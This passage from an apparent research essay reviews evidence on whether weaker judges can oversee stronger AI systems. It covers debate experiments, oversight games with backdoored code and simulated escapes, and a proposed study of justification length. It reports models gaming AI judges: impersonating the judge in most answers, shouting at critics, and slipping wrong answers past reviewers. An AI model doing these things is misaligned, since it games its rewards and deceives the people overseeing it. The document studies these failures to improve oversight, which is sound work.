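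The programs probably caused the improvement. In a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), players with access to the new programs improved significantly, but Korean players who had no access while in the army did not.

Even so, people still play far worse than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) puts the best human ratings below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, at 5,185. Under the usual rating formula, a player 1,285 points behind would expect to win about one game in 1,600. Bilalić and colleagues also report that the improvement measured by Choi's group levelled off in less than two years. If so, players learned a lot from the programs fairly quickly, and much less after that.

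Go players may have had less to learn from programs about openings than they expected. AlphaGo estimated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its famous Move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022). But Beheim analysed the first two moves of 118,348 human games played since 1600 and found that the programs had a modest and brief effect on them. The main families of openings survived, and programs that had never seen a human game rediscovered many of them. Two moves are a crude measure of an opening, but the result suggests that people and programs largely agree on the general approach to openings and differ more in the details.

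A program with a superhuman rating can also have gaps in its knowledge. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against such a program, using an encircling strategy that another AI system had found. He learned it by studying that system's games. People can therefore learn a superhuman program's weaknesses from a second system, which is roughly what debate depends on.

### Learning from engines that keep improving

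Chess comes closer to showing what happens as the gap between people and machines widens, because engines drew level with the best players in the early 2000s and have improved ever since. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players between 1985 and 2021. The top 20 players' moves began to improve in the mid to late 1990s, when engines became useful to them, and kept improving until the early 2010s. Their accuracy then levelled off and fell slightly at the end of the decade, although much stronger engines based on neural networks had just appeared.

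One explanation is that people could no longer learn anything useful at the board from further gains in engine strength. Another is that elite players already made so few mistakes that they had little room to improve. The measure may also miss some kinds of learning. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player. He went 125 elite games without losing between 2018 and 2020, but his moves, as measured by engines, were no better than in 2012–13.

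The difference between chess and Go may be mostly due to timing. Go players met superhuman programs suddenly and had years of ideas to absorb, while chess players had been learning from strong engines for two decades. In both games, people seem to learn a limited amount and then stop improving much, although nobody has run an experiment to test whether their learning levels off or the measure just can't register further gains.

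### Endgame tables and the human window

Some perfect chess play seems impossible to teach. An endgame table lists every possible position with a few pieces and gives the result under perfect play. A computer builds it by starting from every checkmate and working backwards. The tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in total. In one of them, White can force mate but needs 549 moves. A computer can easily check each entry against the entries one move away, but nobody knows an explanation of the whole 549-move win that a player could learn. The chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote of similar wins that a grandmaster would play them no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before.

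Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, worried in the 1970s and 1980s that computers would run power stations and air traffic control in a similarly opaque way. A person can choose a move by calculating ahead, remembering what to do, or combining the two. Michie called the range of methods that people can follow the "human window". A program that examines millions of positions for each move falls outside the window because it needs too much calculation, and a table with millions of entries does because it needs too much memory. Rules of thumb combined with a little looking ahead fit inside.

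This suggests that a system could reduce L, the justification length, by giving the head of security more to memorise, but at some point that becomes as impractical as a longer argument.

People have had mixed results learning from chess endgame tables. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson built a table for queen against rook, an ending that experts thought they understood. The US champion Walter Browne bet that he could beat the table's defence within the 50 moves that the rules allowed, from a position where perfect play wins the rook in 31, but he failed. After several weeks of study he tried again from another 31-move position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, which was within the limit but 19 moves slower than perfect play.

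John Roycroft, an endgame expert, had less success with two bishops against a knight. For more than a century players had believed that one defensive set-up secured a draw, until Thompson's table showed in 1983 that the bishops win in at most 66 moves. Roycroft studied the table at length with help from Michie's colleagues, but didn't find a method that won reliably.

Programs written to extract rules from the tables had a similar problem. Ross Quinlan's learning program produced decision trees for rook against knight that were accurate, but chess experts couldn't follow them. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, got more readable trees for another ending by having an expert divide the problem into parts a player would recognise. In 2009 Matej Guid, Ivan Bratko and colleagues used a table to write teaching instructions for mate with bishop and knight, which takes at most 33 moves. They also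 relied on an expert, and they aimed for a strategy people could remember rather than the fastest win.

These successes involved fairly short wins and did not require perfect play. That is encouraging for overseers, who usually need to make the right choice rather than find the best possible plan. The 549-move win is less encouraging, because any simpler method might give up the win at some point.

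But the tables may be a misleading model of a highly capable AI system. They come from listing every position rather than from better judgement, and a program with better judgement than AlphaZero might be just as unable to make sense of the 549-move win. Nobody can list every possible way to run a hospital, so a system that runs one well must rely on patterns that cover many cases. Such patterns should be easier to teach than a list, though there may still be too many for one person to remember.

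### Whether stronger systems explain better

More capable systems won't necessarily find shorter justifications, because skill at solving problems may not make a system good at explaining them. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (2025), by Quan Shi and colleagues, tested this with 118 people. Each person discussed with an AI model how to approach a coding or mathematics problem, then had to solve it alone, which showed what they had taken from the discussion.

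Models with higher benchmark scores generally left people better able to solve the problems, but some models helped much more or much less than their scores predicted. If this holds for wider gaps between model and human ability, explanations to overseers could be much longer than necessary. Developers might be able to fix part of this by training models to teach, which most of their training does not directly reward.

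An overseer could also try to learn by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of this text affect what comes next. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. They counted the deleted sentence as having mattered if the new one meant something very different. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions, trying each time to pick the one sentence out of four that had mattered.

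Readers were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. Spending longer on a question didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half the readers agreed, their shared answer was right only 40% of the time. Readers were right 38% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3.

The problems were grade-school arithmetic, so the readers could presumably follow the reasoning. In one example, the target sentence gave the length of a sprint. It depended on the model's earlier remark that it should go step by step. When that remark was removed, the model started with a question about what to find first. Deleting a sentence can therefore change the order of a model's statements without changing its method or answer, and some of the readers' errors may come from such cases. The head of security can still check an argument even if she misjudges what led the model to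 write it. The result is more worrying if she hopes to learn from the system's past reasoning how it thinks and predict where it will go wrong.

### The cost of reaching the frontier

Even if people can learn each new concept, they may have to learn more concepts before they can judge new work. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 study of US patents, Jones found that inventors' age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors were also becoming more specialised, and their teams were growing by about 17% per decade. A second study, of Nobel prizewinners and great inventors, found that they began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its start.

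If the preparation an expert needs grows by 0.6 years per decade, a century of research adds six years. If AI systems did a century's worth of research in ten years, and the preparation needed grew in proportion, someone who began training at the start of that decade would finish well behind the frontier. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows why a slow trend could matter much more if discovery sped up.

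The trends have other possible explanations. Universities may require longer training for reasons unrelated to how much there is to know, and cheap communication makes large teams easier to run. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This could be because good ideas have become harder to find rather than because existing ones take longer to learn, and an overseer only has to learn existing ones.

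The burden can also fall. Jones and Bruce Weinberg reported in 2011 that the share of Nobel-winning physicists who did their prize-winning work by the age of 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, while quantum mechanics was replacing older theory. Young physicists could contribute early because much of what their elders knew mattered less. In chess, the record for the youngest grandmaster fell from 15 years and 6 months in 1958 to 12 years and 4 months, which Bilalić and colleagues credit to engines, home computers and the internet. But the standard for becoming a grandmaster is roughly fixed, while a research frontier keeps moving. The record therefore shows that machines can help people learn faster, but not that people can learn as fast as machines make discoveries.

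The inventors Jones describes coped with the burden by specialising and working in teams, and a group of overseers can do the same. The hospital could have one person learn lattices and another learn clinic operations, so neither would have to learn both. But they would have to explain their conclusions to each other before anyone could approve a plan that depended on both subjects.

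## How well weaker judges assess stronger systems as the gap widens

An overseer who lacks a system's knowledge may still be able to tell when it is wrong. Researchers test this by having a judge, a person or a weaker AI model, assess a stronger model's work on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Some also vary the capability gap between the judge and the model. These studies provide the most direct evidence on overseeing stronger systems, but almost none of them measure how long the justifications are.

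### Accuracy at a fixed budget

In a typical experiment, every judge reads about the same amount, such as three rounds of debate, and the researchers record how often the judges are right. These experiments therefore estimate how accuracy changes with the capability gap at a roughly fixed explanation length. Justification length is instead the fewest steps needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy.

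Suppose a hospital's head of security judges an AI system's proposals from two-page briefs, and her accuracy falls from 90% to 60% when the hospital installs a stronger system. A third page might bring it back to 90%, or she might need 300 pages. It's also possible that no length would help, because the new system is better at making bad proposals sound good. We can't tell which is true from the drop in accuracy alone.

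If judges are right often enough after reading 600 words, the justification for those questions takes at most 600 words. Low accuracy doesn't show that a longer explanation is needed, because there may be a better 600-word explanation that nobody wrote. The theory by Brown-Cohen and colleagues does give the amount a judge must read to decide correctly, but only for idealised debaters.

### Oversight games and Elo ratings

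The most systematic study of widening gaps is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it, and they rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has rating E_G and its opponent has rating E_H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

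$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time, and one 800 points behind about 1%.

Each model has a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They propose that a model can't play a game at all below some level of general ability, that its skill then rises linearly with general ability, and that it finally plays so well that more ability makes no difference.

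They tested this by having models write programs to play a version of Nim, in which players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21 and whoever takes the last token wins. The ratings showed all three phases, although some of the weaker models didn't fit well. The top phase begins when models find the winning strategy, which is to leave the opponent a multiple of five. That strategy takes one sentence to explain, so in this game the justification would stay short however large the gap in general ability.

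The four oversight games were finding a hidden enemy in a group (Mafia), judging a debate, spotting a backdoor in a program, and containing an AI system in a simulated escape attempt (Wargames). Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the ratings and estimated the overseer's chance of success at a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
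|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin, so the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. The other games have much lower success rates, but random play almost never wins them. The estimates are also extrapolations, since the models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a maximum gap of 274 points. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a summary of the project, states that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, although in the paper Debate levels off near 50%.

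The fitted lines may be more informative than the percentages. In Debate, judges' ratings rose with their general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat, so the result depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. This is encouraging, but the questions came from existing datasets and didn't get harder as the debaters improved. As noted earlier, justification length for a fixed question doesn't depend on the gap, so this kind of experiment couldn't have shown justifications getting longer.

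In Backdoor Code, the stronger model contributes something new because it writes the backdoor. Stronger models won more often, but only because they more often produced a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those from weaker models. This is some evidence that the problems weren't becoming harder to judge, though Engels and colleagues say the backdoors were often obvious to people.

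### Oversight in several stages

If the gap between an overseer and a system is too wide, several smaller gaps might be manageable. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next, and the head of security would deal only with the first model. Each explanation could then be short, because each overseer would be only slightly weaker than the model it oversees.

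Engels and colleagues calculated when this helps. Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and that an overseer has an advantage of a rating points over an opponent of equal general ability. If k equal stages cover a total gap of G, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$p(k) = \left(1 + 10^{(G/k - a)/400}\right)^{-k}$$

With a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 600, oversight succeeds 24% of the time with one stage, 58% with two and 68% with four. Using more than four stages slightly lowers the success rate because each extra stage is another chance to fail. If neither side has an advantage, splitting the gap doesn't help. With a 400-point gap, for example, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one stage and 6% with two.

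The success rates in the table already assume the best number of stages for each game. They also assume that each stage succeeds or fails independently, but Engels and colleagues warn that real stages may depend on each other. If the first model learned to hide something from its overseer, it might teach the second model to hide it too.

### Gaps in information and gaps in reasoning

In most earlier debate experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found that such debates raised accuracy to 76% for AI judges and 88% for human judges, compared with 48% and 60% in simple baselines. Optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped judges identify the correct answer.

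An overseer who lacks information can often be given it in one quotation, such as the relevant line of a log file. If she has the whole file but can't follow it, the gap is in reasoning, and that kind of gap could make justifications longer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate still did better than a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer. Stronger debaters also made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies.

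Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was right. Compared with letting the solver defend itself alone, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. (The score averages how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones.)

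In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise its objection without checking it. With only five pairings, it's hard to say whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking mattered more.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges got nearly all the benefit from one critique, so the useful part of the justification seems to have been short at these capability gaps. Alternatively, the rebuttals might have explained more if the models had used them better.

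### Human judges

Recent studies with people have found modest gains. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on scientific and technological topics that most of them knew little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, and each took three turns of up to 100 words, so a whole debate was at most 600 words and took about two and a half minutes to read.

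Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. In a sample that included judges from the group experiments, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

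An overseer who is right 58% of the time is not much use, but such low accuracy doesn't show that the topics needed long explanations. One topic was supersonic airliners, and a photograph of Concorde would correct someone who believed that none had ever flown, if they trusted it. Judges in the experiment had only the claims of two AI systems that contradicted each other. They may have understood the arguments but not known which system to believe.

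*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. AI judges with human personas were more accurate than the people (78.5% against 70.1%).

Carro and colleagues had less success with AI judges. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing would give. A judge's accuracy can therefore fall as it reads more, so an experiment can't determine justification length just by making the debates longer.

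### Wrong verdicts on short arguments

Persuasion alone can produce the decline in accuracy expected in the growing regime. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers. Because the advisers often argued for wrong answers, judges became less accurate as the advisers improved. The questions and the length of their shortest justifications stayed the same.

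Judges can also misjudge very short arguments because they check them badly. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes training small models on grade-school mathematics, using an AI judge's approval as the reward. The judges accepted more and more wrong answers. In one accepted answer, the model correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge needed to check only one sum to find the error.

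Wang tried to find out whether such failures depend on the size gap between judge and model or on the judge's own ability. In one planned comparison, a judge with 6.3 times as many parameters as the model it assessed was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge with 4.9 times as many. If relative size were the cause, the first judge should have lasted at least as long. How badly judges were eventually fooled tracked how well they could tell right from wrong at the start. But Wang had only 12 combinations, too few to formally separate the two explanations, and in all but one the judge was at least as large as the model it assessed.

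Changing the method of checking can remove much of the effect. In *FormalJudge* (2026), AI judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents they assessed grew larger. A method that used AI only to extract simple facts, and left the logic to a conventional solver, stayed above 90% accurate even when a 7-billion-parameter model judged a 72-billion-parameter one. The agents' behaviour was the same under both methods, so the ordinary judges can't have become less accurate because short justifications no longer existed. The solver method only helps if someone can state what to check in a form the solver accepts, which would be hard for the hospital's privacy policy.

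### One more turn for a weaker judge

One experiment comes close to measuring how much more a judge needs to read to get an equally good result. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. When the model argued alone, it learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included text impersonating the judge or a critic. Training a critic alongside it kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers.

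The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts became much less reliable when it saw one critique and no reply. But when they let the solver give one short reply to the critique, the trained model was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

That is encouraging for the bounded regime, but it is only one data point. Offsetting the next loss of judging ability might take one more turn or fifty. Kenton and colleagues widened the gap by handicapping the judge, so the mathematics stayed the same, and the accuracy they nearly restored was the solver's rather than the judge's. They also report that the solver used its extra turn partly to write in capital letters and accuse the critic.

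In early runs with no word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long text. Allowing longer arguments was therefore not a fair test of whether judges improved. Limits of up to 150 words prevented critics from winning through length, but also stopped them from fully explaining subtle mistakes.

Another of their tests comes closer to the problem of experts who know more than they can convey. A critic trained to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately. When the researchers instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or the feedback was noisy. The critic could also have improved slowly because its justifications needed more words than the limit allowed, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

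### The price of answers that people can check

Developers can also set a fixed limit on how much overseers have to read and train the system to stay within it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model only to get grade-school mathematics problems right. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

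Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model against a small verifier. In one role, the model earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the other for wrong ones that convinced it. They retrained the verifier each round on the new solutions. After several rounds, the model solved far more problems in the first role than it had before training, and people could check its solutions about as well as before. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss they call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% for the model trained against the verifier and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. At those rates, an overseer who insisted on checkable answers would get a quarter fewer correct ones.

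Training worked at intermediate gaps, when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the larger model's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that too limited a verifier may be unable to check solutions, but they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. When the verifier was as large as the model, the solutions were accurate but also hard to read.

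Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other translates the solution into a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary method. The translations generally became shorter and more structured during training. If this result holds more widely, some of the tax comes from making one model do both jobs rather than from a lack of short justifications. However, Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they note that the ordinary method may have suffered because its model had no room to reason before writing its proof.

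Research from late 2026 suggests that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so someone will often have to build the justification afterwards. It doesn't need to match how the system found its answer, as long as the overseer can check it. Kim and Lee's translator had an easier task because it started from a written solution. Their experiments also used grade-school problems, which all have short solutions that a person can follow, so they don't show how a translator would handle an answer without such a solution.

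## What measurements would tell the two regimes apart

To tell the bounded regime from the growing one, researchers would need to fix the accuracy a weaker judge must reach and measure how much the judge has to read to reach it. Most experiments with weaker judges do the reverse. The questions would also have to get harder as the systems improve, since a fixed set of questions can't show growth in the length of explanations.

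### A core design

The following design is a proposal and not a published protocol, although some of its parts come from the literature.

1. Recruit overseers who pass the same entrance test, and choose an error rate, such as 5%. Each person judges only one proposal, so that nobody learns the subject during the study. (Carro and colleagues did this with their human judges.)
2. Choose five AI systems of increasing strength. Each makes 300 proposals about questions that the weaker systems can't answer, and half of the proposals are wrong.
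3. Use only questions whose answers the researchers already know. These could come from chess endgame tables, machine-checked theorems, programs with planted flaws, or forecasts of events that have since happened.
4. Write an explanation of each proposal in at most 10 steps, another in at most 20, and so on, doubling up to 1,280. Show each version to someone new.
5. For each system, record the shortest length at which overseers are wrong at most 5% of the time, or record that no length was enough.

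The share of wrong proposals has to stay fixed because people sensibly check less when mistakes are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models checking as a search in which the time needed to find a defect is exponential with mean κ, so that

$$\Pr[\text{found within } V \text{ minutes}] = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

If κ is 20 minutes, an hour of checking finds 95% of defects. In this model, making defects ten times rarer shortens the best checking time by about 2.3κ, or 46 minutes here, and below a certain defect rate checking isn't worth doing. If the measurement used each system's natural mix of good and bad proposals, explanations might seem to get shorter only because the systems made fewer mistakes.

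A second part of the study would give the old questions to the newer systems. If the explanations for those questions got longer, the newer systems would just be worse at explaining. Researchers could also have one translator model, like the one Kim and Lee trained, write up every system's solutions. That would separate the ability to solve problems from the ability to explain them, as long as the translator could still follow the strongest system.

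Page counts alone wouldn't tell the two regimes apart. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns that the time it takes to evaluate an output depends on its novelty, the available evidence, the reader's expertise and the stakes, as well as its length. Overseers would have to mark every step they couldn't check directly, and the researchers would have to expand those steps.

The full design takes 12,000 judgements. At a minute a step, that is about 64,000 hours of reading, or 32 working years, so AI judges would probably have to do most of the early testing. How well they can stand in for people depends on how closely their judgements match. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, compared three small AI models with 19 students who judged answers to mathematics problems. The models' agreement with the students (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.07 when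 they judged bare answers immediately and 0.48 when they reasoned first. In Carro and colleagues' study, the debates that helped human judges lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85% to 79%. It would be safer to let AI judges pick out promising short explanations and have people make the final test.

### The closest existing measurement

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a design fairly close to this one in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They showed a weak model the first 2% of a strong model's correct reasoning, then 4%, and so on, and had the weak model finish the problem each time. They recorded the first point at which it got the right answer. The study covered 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles.

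Reasoning by the more accurate models tended to help the weak models less, though the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the four most accurate, ranked first.

These results don't give justification lengths, because Roytburg and colleagues measured progress as a percentage of the reasoning. A tenth of the average reasoning is about 570 tokens for one of their models and 69 for another. The weak models also had to solve problems rather than judge proposals that might be wrong, and the opening part of someone's reasoning, including any false starts, is rarely the shortest explanation. The data are public, so recounting them in tokens would be an easy first step. The recount would compare how well the systems explain the same problems, but it wouldn't show whether new problems need longer explanations.

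### Why a search gives only an upper bound

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for short proofs in Lean. A language model proposes many shorter versions of a proof, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the model starts again from the shortest that remains. This reduced the average proof length from 334 tokens to 75 for school-competition problems, and from 1,468 to 811 for harder university-competition problems. One proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76.

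Gu and colleagues ran six rounds with 64 attempts each, then two with 1,024, and the proofs got significantly shorter again. The length found therefore depends on the amount of searching, and is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

Finding the shortest explanation reliably may be infeasible. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) concerns resolution, the simple proof method in which the pigeonhole principle has only very long proofs. It proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a resolution proof that is at most polynomially longer than the shortest. It is hard even to distinguish formulas with short proofs from formulas whose proofs are all enormous. For a formula of size 10,000, that is very roughly the difference between 10,000 lines and 10^30. This is a worst-case result about one proof method, but it is a good reason not to conclude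 from a failed search that no short explanation exists.

A search for explanations that people can follow would use a panel of overseers in place of Lean, and panels make mistakes. Suppose that people who read a shortened explanation reach the right judgment only 80% of the time. All 20 members of a panel would still be right about 1% of the time. If the researchers try 100 such versions, at least one will probably pass by luck, and they will report a length that is too short. That length is a trustworthy upper bound only after a new group of people has tested the winning version.

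The search may also do worse on long explanations. Gu and colleagues found that longer proofs were harder to shorten. Before the search, the university-level proofs were 4.4 times as long as the school-level ones, and afterwards they were nearly 11 times as long. The university-level theorems may need proofs that much longer, or the search may have stopped further from their minimum length. If stronger systems start from longer derivations, a search that stops short in this way could make explanations appear to grow in the bounded regime.

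To guard against this, researchers could plot the shortest explanation length found against search effort for each system. If the strongest system's curve is still falling steeply when the search ends, the shortest explanation found may be much longer than necessary. A short explanation at a wide capability gap is therefore much better evidence for the bounded regime than a long one is for the growing regime.

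Researchers should record each explanation's length and its sensitivity to a single mistake, because random checking works only on the less sensitive explanations. Li and colleagues define this sensitivity as the solution of a linear program. For simple rules such as a majority vote, researchers could calculate it for every explanation in the study.

### Extrapolating from three points

Suppose the study finds explanations of 10, 20 and 30 steps at gaps of 1, 2 and 3. This would suggest that each unit of gap adds ten steps. If the third length were 40 instead, the results would suggest that length doubles with each unit, but the quadratic 5g² − 5g + 10, where g is the gap, would fit them exactly too.

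| Gap | Ten steps per unit | Quadratic | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 160 | 320 |
| 10 | 100 | 460 | 5,120 |

The head of security can check 1,440 steps in three days. At gap 10, she could easily check an explanation as long as linear or quadratic growth predicts, but one as long as doubling predicts would take her nearly eleven days. The data for linear growth and doubling differ only by ten steps at gap 3, and a slightly better search could remove that difference. Even perfect measurements at the first three gaps wouldn't separate quadratic growth from doubling, so a measurement at gap 6 would help far more than repeating them.

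The capability gap also has no natural unit. Engels and colleagues used ratings from a public chatbot site, but others might use computing power. If another scale put the three systems at 1, 2 and 4, then explanation lengths of 10, 20 and 40 would lie on a straight line. A forecast of "exponential growth" means little unless it specifies the scale and the gap the overseer will face. It may be more useful to ask how many more generations of systems will produce explanations that fit within her budget.

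### The share of decisions over budget

Average explanation length can be misleading. Suppose 95 of every 100 proposals from one system need 10 steps to explain and the other five need 5,000, for an average of about 260. Every proposal from a second system needs 300. The second system has the higher average, but the head of security can handle everything it proposes. With the first, she has to guess on five proposals in every 100 and will be wrong on perhaps half of those, an error rate of 2.5%. That rate understates the problem if the five include the $50 million decisions.

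An average length also can't include decisions for which no explanation would be long enough, although these clearly count as over budget. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a verifier with a finite "fatigue limit" that questions a stronger model over several rounds. The verifier did well on graduate-level physics and chemistry but was close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions for which it lacked the necessary knowledge.

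The core study should therefore report what share of decisions remains unsettled at each budget. This requires several judges per decision instead of one. If none of 300 decisions exceeds a budget, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such decisions would.

Overseers can have less time for each decision if systems make more proposals. In an example from *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), machines can check 20% of outputs and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% get checked. If the number of outputs doubled and people had no more time, the share checked would fall to 40%.

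AI assistance could increase the budget, perhaps enormously. If each explanatory step counted as one operation in the idealised debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a judge would read about 10 bits for 100 steps and about 15 for 5,120, so the two forecasts at gap 10 would hardly differ. Real debaters may help much less, so researchers should run the study once with unaided overseers and once with the best help available. They should keep the results separate, because length could grow without limit in the first run yet stay within budget in the second.

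Catalini and colleagues suggest that liability and insurance rules also affect how much a firm will spend on checking. Training helps too, but in their model, time spent practising leaves less of the working day for checking.

### Confounds and their controls

A study can miss growth in explanation length if it includes only cases that could be explained. Roytburg and colleagues kept only problems that all their large models had solved. This made the models easier to compare, but it removed the problems that only the strongest models could solve, where growth would show up. One of their measures also left out cases in which the weak model never reached the answer. A study can avoid this bias by drawing its sample before anyone tries to explain anything and counting every failure as over budget.

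A first explanation can be hundreds of times longer than necessary, as the rewriting of the Riemann proof showed. Researchers should measure the length of both the first explanation and the best one found with a fixed amount of effort, using the same amount for every system. They should also limit the search to the time that a real decision would allow.

**Cooperative and misleading explainers.** *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that AI verifiers caught fewer mistakes when stronger models had made them. Stronger models often carried an early mistake through the rest of the solution, which made the result look sound. But their mistakes also tend to be on harder questions, which could explain part of the effect. To control for question difficulty, researchers could randomly assign each explainer to argue for the right or the wrong answer to the same question.

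The score also has to penalise explanations that merely persuade. Zhu and colleagues have a judge assess each answer first without its explanation and then with it. They sort the cases into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judge's first verdict was right, and average the judge's accuracy across the groups. A judge who accepts everything scores 50%, even if 90% of the answers are right. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to score among the lowest, mainly because judges accepted more of their wrong answers. The students were right 84% of the time without explanations and 81% with them, so the explanations didn't improve their accuracy.

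A test that uses random wrong answers will probably miss obfuscated arguments, because most wrong answers contain a flaw that somebody can find. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls for a dataset of questions on which a dishonest debater could use such arguments successfully. The core study would need such a dataset before anyone could apply its results to systems that might be trying to deceive their overseers.

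Roytburg and colleagues found that their measure helped predict how well weak models could check reasoning in mathematics and logic, but was less useful for reasoning that depended on facts. Researchers should therefore run the design on both kinds of question and keep the results separate. Practical decisions are harder to mark than proofs, since a good decision can turn out badly, but researchers can simulate the decisions and set the risks themselves. UK AISI also wants realistic problems on which more capable models do no better than weaker ones, or do worse, and these would be a particularly demanding test.

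### What the results would mean for an AI system that asks for help

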